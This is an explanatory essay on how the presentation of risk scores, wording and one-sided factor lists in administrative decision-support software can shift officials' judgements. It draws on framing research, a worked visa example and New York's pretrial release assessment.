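# Framing effects in decision-support software for administrative decisions

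## What the official sees, and what counts as a framing effect

Decision-support software for administrative decisions prepares a case for the public official who has the legal power to decide it. Visa offices, benefit agencies, bail courts and child-protection services all use such software. It may pick facts out of the file, predict how likely an unwanted event is, or propose an outcome. The official then grants, refuses, detains or refers. A framing effect is a change in the official's judgement caused by how the screen presents the information. Psychologists and political scientists have studied framing for decades, mostly in students and voters. It is still partly unclear how much of what they found applies to officials at work.

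### Discretion, and where the software comes in

Some official decisions require no judgement. If a programme admits only people aged 18 or over, checking a date of birth is enough to decide. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* places software that applies such a limit outside the country's rules on automated decisions, because it replaces no one's judgement. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980) defines a discretionary power, by contrast, as one that lets an authority choose the most appropriate of several lawful decisions, and says the authority should consider only the factors relevant to the particular case.

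In practice, the line between discretionary and non-discretionary decisions is unclear. Under the Government of Canada's *Immigration and Refugee Protection Regulations* (2013), an officer "shall" issue a visitor visa if the applicant meets a list of conditions, one of which is that the applicant "will leave Canada by the end of the period authorized". Nobody can observe a future departure, and the rule doesn't specify how probable it must be, so the officer has to weigh the applicant's job, family and travel history. The Supreme Court of Canada said more generally in *Baker v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (1999) that most administrative decisions involve some implicit discretion. From here on, "discretionary decision" means any decision in which the law leaves the official to weigh several considerations.

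The same judgment describes decision support on paper. Ms. Baker had asked to stay in Canada on humanitarian grounds. A junior officer, Lorenz, summarised her written application and recommended an outcome. A senior officer, Caden, read the summary, the recommendation and the supporting material, then made the decision. Lorenz's notes gave the number of Ms. Baker's children in capital letters. In the notes, Lorenz also predicted that she would strain the welfare system, probably for life, although a psychiatrist's letter said that with treatment she could return to being a productive member of society. The Court found that a reasonable observer would see bias in the notes, and remarked that the capitals might suggest to a reader that the children were a reason to refuse. Caden's signature did not remove the appearance of bias, because Lorenz had played too central a part in the decision.

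Adding software to Lorenz's desk hardly changes the structure. According to the Government of Canada, its directive on automated decisions applies even when an officer makes the final decision, as long as a system generates "an assessment, recommendation, score, summary or other information" for the officer to read. *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* argues that discretion does not happen in the algorithm itself, so it has to survive in the organisation around it. If that is right, discretion depends a good deal on what the screen allows the official to weigh.

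A fairly full screen has six parts. Selected facts are the few entries, such as age, occupation and earlier refusals, that the software takes from a much longer file. A risk score is a number or grade that predicts an unwanted event, such as an overstay or a missed court date. Reasons are the factors the tool lists in support of a score or an outcome. A recommendation proposes an action, which goes beyond prediction because moving from "20% risk" to "refuse" requires a judgment about how much risk is tolerable. Action buttons record the decision, and they can make one outcome take more work than another. A summary condenses the file into a paragraph or two. Many tools have only some of these parts, and deployed tools such as Chinook, which Canadian visa officers have used, combine them differently.

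### One visa file, worked through

We can only say that a screen has distorted a judgement if we have some idea of what the judgement should be. Real files rarely provide that, so the example below uses an invented file, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

An official handling a visitor visa application has to judge whether the applicant will leave on time. Suppose that of every 500 comparable applicants, 400 leave on time and 100 overstay. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so the odds of leaving on time are 400 to 100, or 4 to 1. These are the prior odds, the official's starting point before opening the file. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the probability, which is 4/5, or 80%.

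Each fact in the file then moves the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the fact is if the visitor will leave on time than if the visitor will not. Take a permanent job. Suppose 60% of the people who leave have one, against 20% of those who overstay. The ratio is 3. Counting heads gives the same answer: 240 of the 400 leavers have a permanent job and so do 20 of the 100 overstayers, so among applicants with such a job the odds are 240 to 20, or 12 to 1, which is 4 multiplied by 3. In general,

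odds after the fact = odds before the fact × likelihood ratio.

A ratio above 1 marks a favourable factor, a fact that counts for the outcome the applicant wants, and a ratio below 1 marks an adverse factor, which counts against it. The file contains three of each.

| Fact in the file | Likelihood ratio | Odds of leaving on time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before opening the file) | | 4 to 1 | 80% |
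| Permanent job, with leave approved | 3 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| Brother overstayed a visa in the same country | 1/3 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Spouse and children remain at home | 2 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| One earlier visa refusal | 1/2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Came home on time from two earlier trips | 2 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Little money in the bank | 1/2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The order makes no difference. The favourable ratios multiply to 12 and the adverse ones to 1/12, so the whole file gives 4 × 12 × 1/12 = 4. The official now knows six things about the applicant and should hold exactly the opinion held at the start, 80%. (An official who saw only some of the six could do the arithmetic perfectly and end up somewhere else.)

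Multiplying in this way assumes that the facts are independent within each group. Among people who leave on time, if one of these facts is true of a person, the others are no more or less likely to be true, and the same holds among people who overstay. The invented file is assumed to meet this condition, but real files constantly break it. For example, people with permanent jobs tend to have savings, so an official who counts both at full strength counts some of the same evidence twice.

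### One fact, two wordings

Decision-support software can show an official reviewing a visa file either "80 of 100 such visitors leave on time" or "20 of 100 such visitors overstay." These are equivalence frames, two wordings that state the same fact.

The best-known demonstration is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three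 chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

Their explanation is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a neutral reference point, and that each further life adds less than the one before, in both directions. The square root can stand in for such a curve, purely as an illustration. Saving 200 for certain is then worth √200, about 14.1, against √600 ÷ 3, about 8.2, for the gamble, so certainty wins. For deaths the certain loss of 400 weighs √400, or 20, and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 weighs about 16.3. The gamble now hurts less. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this sketch leaves out.)

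Tversky and Kahneman hold that a preference between options should not reverse when only the description changes. Political scientists call this rule preference invariance, and the reversal breaks it. Druckman (2001) explains in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* that if someone supports a programme when it is said to yield 95% employment but opposes it when it is said to yield 5% unemployment, we cannot tell whether that person supports the programme. In administrative decisions, two applicants with identical files could get different answers because two offices bought software with different labels, even though a label is hardly a factor relevant to the particular case.

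"Positive or negative wording" covers several different things. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) attributes the confused evidence to researchers treating them as one, and distinguishes three kinds of framing. Risky choice framing changes how willing people are to take a gamble, as in the disease problem. Attribute framing changes how people rate a single thing, and goal framing changes how persuasive a message is. A risk score is mostly a case of attribute framing, since it assigns one proportion to one person. In the standard example, from *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (Levin and Gaeth), consumers rated ground beef more favourably when the label read "75% lean" than when it read "25% fat". The gap shrank once people had tasted the meat, which is some reason to expect weaker effects in officials who read the file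 as well as the label. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) points out that equivalence frames can also differ in scale alone, since the same rate can be given per 100 people or per 10,000.

Framing effects are more fragile than their fame suggests. In the research that Druckman reviewed, they tended to fade when people had to give a rationale for their choice. Many officials must give written reasons, which *Baker v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* made a duty for decisions like the one in that case. Druckman also reran the disease problem with party names on the programmes. With neutral labels, 68% chose the certain option under the "saved" wording and 24% under the "die" wording. When the certain option carried the name of the respondent's own party, the figures were 74% and 59%. A recommendation on an official's screen might similarly reduce the effect of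 wording, though this is a guess based on students' responses to party labels.

Part of the classic framing effect in the disease problem seems to come from what the wording leaves out. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, which examined 81 variants of such problems, reports that the usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the descriptions give only the positive half, only the negative half, or both.

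The more fundamental objection is that reacting to the wording may be sensible. Sher and McKenzie observe in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that a listener learns both the stated fact and that the speaker chose to put it this way. If speakers choose wording A more often when some relevant background condition holds than when it does not, hearing A is evidence for that condition (its likelihood ratio is above 1). In the visa case, a colleague who says "one in five of these people overstay" may be passing on a worry about this applicant. Sher and McKenzie therefore want to replace logical equivalence with information equivalence, and to call a reaction irrational only if the choice of wording carries no relevant information.

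This defence is weaker for software than for colleagues. If a template prints "risk of overstay" on every file, the wording is equally likely for applicants who will leave and for those who will not. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so it should not change anyone's estimate of whether this applicant will leave. It may still reveal what the ministry worries about, which is information about policy. A summary written for each case may tell the official something about the applicant, because its wording can vary with the file.

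### Different facts from one file

An emphasis frame selects or orders true facts so that some considerations are more prominent than others. One screen can open with the applicant's job and family, another with the brother's overstay and the earlier refusal, and both can be entirely accurate. According to Brugman, about nine in ten frames in political-communication experiments are emphasis frames.

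Emphasis frames do not break preference invariance, because the two versions give people different things to think about. Druckman's example is a hate group that wants to hold a rally. Someone who would allow it as a matter of free speech may oppose it after hearing about public safety, without being inconsistent. Similarly, an official who learns of the brother's overstay in the visa file and divides the odds by three has reasoned correctly from the evidence on the screen. If the resulting estimate is inaccurate, the selection of evidence is at fault, at least where the official had no reason to suspect that it was one-sided.

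That verdict fits omission better than it fits emphasis in the everyday sense. Suppose all six facts are on the screen and only their order differs, or one is in capitals. Druckman would probably still call this an emphasis frame, judging by how he treats an old survey in which 36% of Americans said Communist reporters should be free to work in the United States, but 73% said so when first asked about American reporters in Russia. He reasons that the earlier question brought a norm of even-handedness to mind, which is a new consideration. But an official who can already see all six facts gains no new consideration when the software reorders them. If the official's decision changes anyway, the change is harder to defend and comes close to the inconsistency that equivalence frames expose.

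Researchers also disagree about whether people weigh an emphasised consideration or merely absorb it. Many writers assumed that repeating an idea makes it come to mind more easily and that judgement follows automatically. Druckman cites experiments in which Nelson, Oxley and colleagues found no sign of this, and found that people consciously weighed how much each consideration mattered. This is encouraging for officials, provided they have time to weigh the considerations.

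### Perceived risk, the decision and its quality

Studies of these screens measure at least three things. Perceived risk is the official's estimate of how likely the unwanted event is. The decision is what the official does. Decision quality is how good that decision is by some standard that doesn't depend on the official's own judgment.

A frame can change an official's perception of risk without changing the decision. Suppose a new label lowers an official's estimate that the visitor will leave from 80% to 70%. An official who grants visas at anything above 60% still grants this one, while a colleague who requires 75% now refuses. A display can also change the decision without changing the estimate, by persuading the official that 80% is no longer good enough. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments and found that political framing had medium-sized effects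 on citizens' attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on their behaviour. The gap between opinion and action may well be narrower for officials, because acting on an opinion takes them one click and is part of their job.

Quality is the hardest of the three to measure. In the invented file, the correct estimate is set at 80%, so an experimenter can measure how far a display shifts people's estimates from it. That doesn't show whether refusing is a mistake, because the law sets no figure for when to refuse. With real cases, researchers could check whether visitors left on time, but only for those who were admitted, since refused applicants never have the chance. Researchers therefore use other standards, such as whether officials treat like cases alike or consider every relevant factor, and a display can do well on one of these and badly on another.

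## Risk numbers: failure or success, percentages or people, labels or ranges

Suppose a statistical model estimates from a visa file that the applicant has a 20% chance of overstaying. Someone still has to choose among several ways to show that figure on screen.

| What the screen shows | Why it might change a judgement |
|---|---|
| "20% chance of overstaying" | The official thinks about the outcome the screen names |
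| "80% chance of leaving on time" | The same, with the favourable outcome named |
| "20 of 100 similar visitors overstay" | The official pictures twenty people overstaying |
| "Medium risk" | The word comes with an evaluation, and the official has to guess the number |
| "10–30% chance of overstaying" | The official sees doubt, and can settle on either end |

The two percentages and the count of people are equivalence frames. "Medium risk" is different because it replaces the number with somebody's opinion of it. A range adds a claim about how precise the forecast is.

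Most of the experiments below come from psychiatry and the criminal courts, where professionals often receive written predictions about whether someone will be violent or miss a hearing. Nearly all are vignette experiments, in which people judge invented cases that differ only in the feature being tested.

### Percentages or people

This line of work began with *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000). The study surveyed forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess patients for courts and secure hospitals. *Affect and Deliberation* (Peters, 2020) gives the wording of the key question. A Mr. James Jones has spent several weeks in an acute mental health facility, and a psychologist whose opinion the reader respects has assessed him for discharge. One group read that patients similar to Mr. Jones had a 20% probability of committing an act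 of violence in the first several months after discharge. The other group read that of every 100 such patients, 20 would commit one. Of the clinicians who saw the percentage, 21.3% would have kept him in hospital, compared with 40.6% of those who saw the count.

Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2004), in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, explain the gap by what they call "imaging the numerator". A reader who meets "20 of every 100 patients" pictures the twenty violent patients and neglects the other eighty. They compare this to an experiment in which Denes-Raj and Epstein offered people a dollar for drawing a red jelly bean. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over a bowl with 1 in 10, even though they knew the odds were worse, because they felt they had a better chance when they could see more red beans.

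The clinicians' notes fit this account. When the risk was 10%, those who saw a percentage wrote things like "Very few people are violent". Those who saw "1 out of 10" wrote "He could be the 1 out of 10", or imagined "Some guy going crazy and killing people". The instructions asked for these thoughts before the answer, so the clinicians probably did not make them up afterwards to justify their answers. The frightening images may still have accompanied the judgements without causing them.

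The direction of the effect depends on whether the clinician reads the number or produces it. When Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor had clinicians estimate the risk themselves, answers on a frequency scale were lower on average than answers on a probability scale. Yet at any given level of likelihood, clinicians rated the patient as a higher risk if the figure came from the frequency scale. Estimates also fell when the answer scale had more room for small probabilities, even after clinicians were taught how to make such judgements. Software that asks officials to enter their own estimates therefore has a second framing problem, because the design of the answer box can affect the estimate.

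If counts of people affect decisions because people are easy to picture, a vivid description of the violence should have the same effect. Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002), in *Communicating violence risk*, tested this on 226 experienced clinical psychologists with a professional interest in forensic work. Both the count and the vivid description made decisions more cautious, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities. Finding both effects in the same group gives some support to the imagery account, but a pattern confined to one subgroup of a sample this size needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

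*An Exploration of Barriers and Facilitators to Risk Assessment* (Jefferies-Sewell, 2016) reports a British experiment that found a smaller effect in a broader group of doctors. In it, 678 general adult psychiatrists read one short case and then a risk statement that gave either a percentage or a count, together with the word "high" or "low". The underlying risk was the same throughout. More psychiatrists admitted the patient after reading a count than a percentage, and more did so after reading "high" than "low". Both differences were statistically clear (chi-square values of 7.4 and 7.3), but if the groups were about equal in size, each gap was at most ten percentage points or so, about half the gap in Mr. Jones's case.

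The effect of format did not appear in a University of Alabama dissertation, also called *Communicating violence risk*, in which 403 American judges ruled on whether to commit a person involuntarily to a psychiatric hospital. The judges ruled more strictly when the expert predicted violence than when the expert only described the person's risk or explained how to manage it, but it made no difference whether the prediction was given as a category, a probability or a frequency.

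### Failure or success

A bail report can show that 13 of 100 similar defendants miss court or that 87 of 100 return. The wording supposedly matters because the official thinks about the outcome mentioned in the report and forgets the other. *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021), by the behavioural design organisation ideas42, makes this argument about New York, where lawyers and judges spoke of the risk that a defendant would fail to appear, and the statute was written in the same terms. ideas42 feared that judges would overlook the chance that the defendant would return. It cites research in which lawyers gave higher probabilities to events that the researchers had described more vividly.

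In *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions*, Scurich and John (2011) studied the same question outside bail courts, for commitment to psychiatric hospital. They used actuarial probabilities, which come from statistics on comparable people.

The test closest to real decision-support screens found no framing effect. In *Pretrial risk assessment, release recommendations, and racial bias*, Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023) gave case vignettes to 246 people who work in pretrial courts. They varied whether the risk result named success or failure, whether it was given as a probability or a frequency, whether the risk was low or high, and whether the person charged was Black or White. Neither the success or failure wording nor the number format changed recommendations to release, overall or by race. The researchers conclude that their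 findings do not support changing how risk results are presented to give those results more influence.

Participants took the risk result into account at least for White defendants, so its wording could have mattered there. They were more likely to attach conditions to release when the result was high than when it was low. For Black defendants, the risk level made no such difference, which is more worrying than any finding about wording. If officials apply the score to some people and not to others, rewording it will not help much.

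### A word in place of the number

Many tools print only a grade of low, medium or high. Grades are appealing partly because the law uses similar language. *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* collects American standards for psychiatric commitment, which refer to people who are "dangerous" or who pose a "substantial risk of serious bodily harm to others", without giving a figure. An official who has to decide whether a risk is substantial will find "high risk" easier to use than "20%", because the label comes close to answering the legal question. But this means that whoever set the boundary between medium and high has already made part of the official's judgement.

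A grade on its own seems to make people overestimate the risk. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* summarises a 2019 experiment by Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues, in which 155 former jurors listened to a recording of an expert testifying about a defendant's risk of violence. Some jurors heard only that he was a "medium risk", some heard only what treatment and supervision he would need, some heard only a numerical probability, and some heard all three. Those who heard only the grade or only the treatment plan severely overestimated how likely he was to be violent. Adding the number lowered the estimates. A bar chart and a medical comparison meant to explain the number had no further effect.

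The jurors' views on sentencing and release did not differ between the groups. Batastini and colleagues suspect that the seriousness of the crime outweighed everything else. With six versions of the testimony, each group also had only about 26 jurors, so the study could have missed a modest effect on decisions. Giving people a number does not reliably help them judge risk accurately either. In another experiment on the same question, *Does the format of the message affect what is heard* (2019), participants overestimated the risk whatever format they heard.

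Grades can affect decisions, despite the result with the jurors. The British psychiatrists admitted more patients when the same risk was labelled "high". Labels had a similar effect in a study of health insurance choices that Peters describes. People compared plans on price and satisfaction scores, and 35% chose one of the two plans that were best on quality. Adding lines that divided the scores into bands barely changed that share (36%), but also naming the bands, from "poor" to "excellent", raised it to 53%. Peters regards this as an improvement, because people used more of the information and chose more in line with their stated values. Whether a label helps an official in the same way depends on how well the vendor's definition of "high" matches what is relevant under the law.

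In the Alabama dissertation, judges rated categories the most useful of the three prediction formats as evidence, although categories did not make their rulings stricter.

### A single value or a range

When a tool displays "20%", the figure is usually a rate among past cases with similar scores, although it can look like an exact measure of one person's risk. The rate would differ somewhat with another sample of cases, and the people who share a score are not all alike. Rodriguez argues that a fixed probability may therefore overstate how certain the judgement is. A range such as 10–30% makes the uncertainty visible, but the screen should also explain what the range covers, because an official could easily confuse uncertainty about a group's average with differences between its members.

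ideas42 recommended a range for an unrelated reason. It cites experiments in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output slightly. A range gives the official room to do that.

In *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025) gave 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence attorneys across the United States a case with a risk estimate of 30%, 40%, 50%, or a range from 30% to 50%. The presentation had no effect on their decisions. They either read their own meaning into the value or made up their own criteria for risk.

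The study's design limits what the null result shows. The range centres on 40%, which is also the average of the three single values, so a difference between "range" and "single value" would appear only if most people leaned towards the same end of the range. If prosecutors took 50% from it and defence attorneys 30%, the two could cancel out. In a real case only one official reads the range. A visa officer who refuses anyone with more than a 25% chance of overstaying would not refuse an applicant rated "20%", but could decide either way on one rated "10–30%".

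### Why the results differ

The positive findings come mostly from clinicians judging the risk of violence, and the null findings from courts. The two groups of studies differ in several ways, and no experiment has tested those differences separately.

The outcome being predicted is one factor that may change how much it matters whether risk is shown as a count of people or a percentage. If counts work by evoking frightening images, they should matter less when the outcome is a defendant missing a hearing than when it is a patient attacking someone, and less still when it is a visitor staying too long. The same reasoning suggests that counts call for care in child-protection software, where the unwanted event is harm to a child. This is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments involved child-protection workers.

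Skill with numbers may also affect how strongly people respond to framing. In *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, Peters and Levin (2008) found a large framing effect among people who scored low on numeracy, even after accounting for how attractive they found each option. Among people who scored high, the attractiveness of the options explained nearly all of their choices. But Reyna, Roue and colleagues, in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, tested certified public accountants and found that they were biased despite their high numeracy and reflection.

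Experience does not have a consistent effect either. In the study by Monahan and colleagues, the psychologists who reacted to the format were those who worked in forensic facilities, although they presumably dealt with violent patients most often. Perhaps the wording brought back more memories for them. Knowing about framing may help a little. Mental health professionals who took part in a pilot of Jefferies-Sewell's teaching module were still susceptible to framing afterwards, but the effect was less common among those who had known about it beforehand.

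The effect of wording also depends on how the official already makes decisions. When ideas42 interviewed 21 New York judges, it asked how likely a defendant had to be to return to court before the judge would release that person without bail. One judge replied, "I have never thought about it that way." An official with no threshold in mind has nothing to compare a probability with, however the screen words it, and decides from the charge, the record and the arguments in court.

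Sample size may explain some of the disagreement. If each participant in the study by Zottola and colleagues judged one version, each comparison was between two groups of about 123 people. Samples of that size would usually detect a gap of twenty points, like the one in Mr. Jones's case, but would miss a gap of ten points more often than not. Their result therefore makes a large effect in pretrial courts unlikely, but an effect the size of the one in British psychiatrists remains quite possible.

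The samples are also self-selected. Response rates in the American clinician surveys were 28%, 42.6% and 46.6% (Slovic and Monahan, 2013, *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication, 1996-1998*), and about 18% of the judges in the Alabama study replied. Random assignment keeps the comparison between wordings fair among those who answered, but the clinicians and judges who did not reply might have reacted differently.

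### New York's release assessment

New York City's rewording of a real tool shows how hard it is to learn about framing from a redesign.

A defendant held in custody there appears before a judge within 24 hours of arrest. The judge can release the defendant on recognizance (a promise to return), impose conditions, set bail or order detention. State law had the judge consider only whether the defendant would come back to court, not whether the defendant might commit another crime. From 2003 to 2019, the judge's papers included a sheet from the city's Criminal Justice Agency, presented as an assessment of the defendant's "risk of flight". The sheet listed eight yes-or-no questions about such things as address, job and earlier warrants, with a total score and a recommendation but no probability.

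ideas42 helped to design a replacement, which courts have used since January 2020. Every defendant starts with 25 points and loses some for factors such as recent warrants and convictions. In the printed example, a pending case costs the defendant three points, leaving 22, and the sheet then states that 87 of every 100 people released with that score come back for all their hearings. Below that, a key shows the return rate for every band of scores, from 42 out of 100 at the bottom to 93 at the top.

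That sentence gives the chance of success because most defendants do return to court. It uses a count of people because ideas42 considers "87 out of 100 people" easier to understand than "an 87% chance". As evidence, ideas42 cites a study in which 10% of doctors correctly worked out the chance of breast cancer after a positive screening test when given percentages, and nearly 50% did when given frequencies. Those doctors had to combine several numbers, though, while a judge reading the New York sheet gets one finished number, so the benefit may not carry over. If the imagery account is right, the count instead makes the judge picture 87 people walking back into court.

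The share of people whom the tool recommends for release on recognizance rose from 34.8% to 88.4%. The friendlier wording cannot have caused any of this increase, because the tool calculates its recommendation from a formula and a set of cut-offs before any judge sees the sheet. The figure would still be 88.4% if the sheet read "13 out of 100 fail to return". Crime Lab New York and the research firm Luminosity had built a new formula from more than 1.6 million cases.

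The wording could have affected only the judges' decisions. In the first months, when the tool recommended release on recognizance, judges granted it to 74.5% of Latino defendants, 72.0% of White defendants and 69.4% of Black defendants, so they departed from the recommendation in more than a quarter of these cases. ideas42 gives no matching figures for the old sheet, and a comparison would prove little about the wording. The new sheet arrived in the same month as a bail reform that sharply reduced the kinds of cases in which judges could set bail. The sheet also changed in half a dozen ways at once. For example, the designers moved the recommendation to the bottom, because many judges flip through the packet from the bottom right corner, and gave the details behind each factor, because judges think in reasons more than in statistics.

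All of this comes from the designer, ideas42, which calls the rise in recommendations "a huge improvement". ideas42 says openly that the project aimed to reduce detention and racial disparities while keeping court attendance high. One of the project's design principles was to make the recommendation "seem as reliable as possible". A city may legitimately want less detention, but a sheet designed to achieve that is meant to persuade the judge as well as to inform.

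Naming success also looks less neutral at the bottom of the scale. If the reason for using "return" is that most defendants do, then the wording for the lowest band, where only 42 of 100 return, should be "fail to return". The key uses the same wording for everyone. Consistency is a good reason to do that, and probably a better one than ideas42 gives.

### Stating both forms

An obvious solution is to print both outcomes: "Of 100 visitors with similar files, 80 leave on time and 20 overstay." Nobody then has to choose which outcome to name, and an official who tends to picture the people in the sentence can picture both groups. ideas42 recommended something similar, that the assessment show the chance of return as well as the risk of failure, but the sheet New York adopted prints only the returns.

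The case for stating both outcomes rests mostly on reasoning about why framing effects occur. If they come partly from what the wording leaves out, as in the disease problem, supplying the missing half should weaken them. But the pretrial and psychiatric experiments above compared one form with another and did not test a sentence that gave both outcomes. The order of the outcomes might also matter, since "20 overstay and 80 leave on time" might read as a warning, and "80 leave on time and 20 overstay" as reassurance.

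There is better evidence for combining formats than for combining outcomes. The former jurors who heard only a grade overestimated the risk, but those who also heard a number did not. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) also recommend combining formats in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, based on surveys of 5,520 people in the United Kingdom. They advise giving a person's risk of dying mainly as a percentage and adding the expected number of deaths out of 10,000 for balance, because people perceive the risk as higher when it is given as a number of deaths. The result in Mr. Jones's case went in the same direction, in a very different group of people. The effects were generally small, but Freeman and colleagues point out that small effects still matter across a whole population. The same holds for an agency that handles hundreds of thousands of applications with one template.

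Two forms take longer to read than one, and readers may not like them. But their preferences are a poor guide here, because an official can prefer a display that distorts their judgement. In *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) drew partly on focus groups and an online survey about which messages people understood and preferred. They describe both studies as limited in design and execution, and ask for research that includes risk managers as participants and tests whether different formats lead to different decisions. An agency could cheaply run that experiment on a sentence that states both outcomes by showing one group of officials the failure rate, another the success rate and a third both, then comparing their decisions.

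## Lists that give only reasons against, or only reasons for

A one-sided list of reasons can leave out facts, whereas rewording a risk number changes only how a fact is presented. Even if every reason listed is true and relevant, an official may therefore reach a very different decision than they would have after reading the whole file.

### Half of the visa file

In the invented visa file, the three favourable factors multiply the starting odds of 4 to 1 by 12 and the three adverse factors divide them by 12, so the official's estimate stays at 80%. If the screen shows only the brother's overstay, the earlier refusal and the small bank balance, the odds fall to 4 to 12, or 25%. If it shows only the job, the family at home and the two earlier trips, the odds rise to 48 to 1, or 98%. An official who grants visas to anyone above 60% would refuse this applicant after seeing the first screen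 but grant the visa after seeing the second.

Knowing how the software picked the facts can help an official correct for the missing ones. Suppose the tool checks the same six entries in every file, each entry counts either for or against the applicant, and the tool prints only those that count against. If it prints three, the other three are favourable. An official who knows which six entries the tool checks can work out the missing facts. For instance, if employment is not on the list, the applicant has a permanent job. Multiplying the odds by 3, 2 and 2 brings the estimate back to 80%. An official who knows only that there are three favourable entries, and that a typical one doubles the odds, reaches an estimate of 73%.

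| What the official sees and assumes | Odds of leaving on time | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All six facts | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Adverse facts only, taken as the whole story | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Adverse facts only, and reads the silence about work as "no permanent job" | 1 to 6 | 14% |
| Adverse facts only, but allows for three unseen favourable facts | 8 to 3 | 73% |
| Favourable facts only, taken as the whole story | 48 to 1 | 98% |
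| Favourable facts only, but allows for three unseen adverse facts | 6 to 1 | 86% |

To correct for the selection, the official has to know what the tool examined, which results it prints, and roughly how strong the unprinted facts tend to be. The official can learn only the second of these from a heading such as "Risk factors".

That rule alone is not enough. If the software never shows favourable facts, their absence is equally likely for applicants who will leave and applicants who will overstay, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate. Under the independence assumed for this file, 25% is then the right average for all applicants with these three marks against them, but it is badly wrong for this applicant. A suspicious official who added a few points for fairness would be guessing, because only opening the file can show that the estimate is wrong.

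The 14% in the table comes from the opposite mistake. In the invented population, 40% of the people who leave on time lack a permanent job, compared with 80% of those who overstay, so learning that someone lacks one halves the odds that they will leave on time. An official who assumes that the software would have mentioned a permanent job wrongly halves those odds for a person who has one.

### Why readers correct too little

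Brenner, Koehler and Tversky ran the classic test of whether people make this kind of correction. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (1996), students read about six legal disputes, including one in which a union representative sued a drugstore for having him arrested. Everyone read the same neutral background. Some then read only the plaintiff's arguments, some only the defendant's, and some both. Each student then predicted how many of 20 people who had read both sides would find for the plaintiff.

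The one-sided readers were told repeatedly that the 20 people had seen more than they had, and that their own side had been chosen at random. They did not allow for this enough, and their predictions still favored the side they had read. The average prediction was 12.3 votes among those who read the plaintiff's arguments and 9.5 among those who read the defendant's, compared with 11.3 among those who read both. When actors delivered longer arguments on video to another 203 students, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew to almost five votes.

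The arguments used only facts from the background, so all the readers had the same evidence. The only difference was which parts of it were used in the arguments they read. Unlike in the visa example, the error came from how readers judged the evidence, not from missing facts. Access to the full file may therefore not protect an official whose screen opens with one side's case.

The one-sided readers were also slightly overconfident. Brenner and colleagues asked for a range that would contain the true vote with 90% confidence. Readers who lacked half the arguments should have given wider ranges, but theirs were narrower, averaging 10.4 votes against 11.1 for those who saw both sides. A proposed explanation is that people feel confident when the evidence is consistent, and removing all the contrary entries from a list makes it very consistent. In a later experiment, 60% of participants said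 they would be more confident after seeing both sides, so most people seem to know that one-sided evidence warrants less confidence.

Reading only one side's arguments did not always make predictions less accurate. People who read only the defendant's arguments were as accurate as people who read both sides, apparently because those who read both overestimated support for the plaintiff, and the defendant's arguments happened to offset this. People who read only the plaintiff's arguments were clearly less accurate. Similarly, software that listed only adverse factors could offset excessive leniency among an agency's officials, but the agency would have to know about the leniency to rely on this.

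The bias was largest when the two sides were about equally persuasive. This is a problem for discretionary decisions, because the files that require the most judgement have strong points on both sides.

In the last experiment, half of 149 students first answered whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This simple step reduced the gap between plaintiff and defendant readers from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, the students expected the missing side to be only slightly weaker, so it seems they had overlooked that side rather than dismissed it. A visa screen could display the question "How strong are this applicant's reasons to return?" before accepting a decision. However, an official may no longer think about the question by the two-hundredth file of the week, and answering it would not provide missing facts, such as whether an applicant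 has a job.

Knowing the subject reduces the bias from an incomplete list but does not remove it. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of a 1978 paper) studied diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. The tree showed reasons why a car might not start, such as the battery, the ignition and the fuel system, with a last branch for all other problems. Some people saw the full tree, and others saw it with three main branches removed. Experienced mechanics should have moved the missing failures to "all other problems", but they raised that category by only about half as much as they should have, although they must have known that starting systems can fail. Splitting one branch into two also made that cause seem more important. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the domain were less biased by lists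 with items removed but still did not correct fully.

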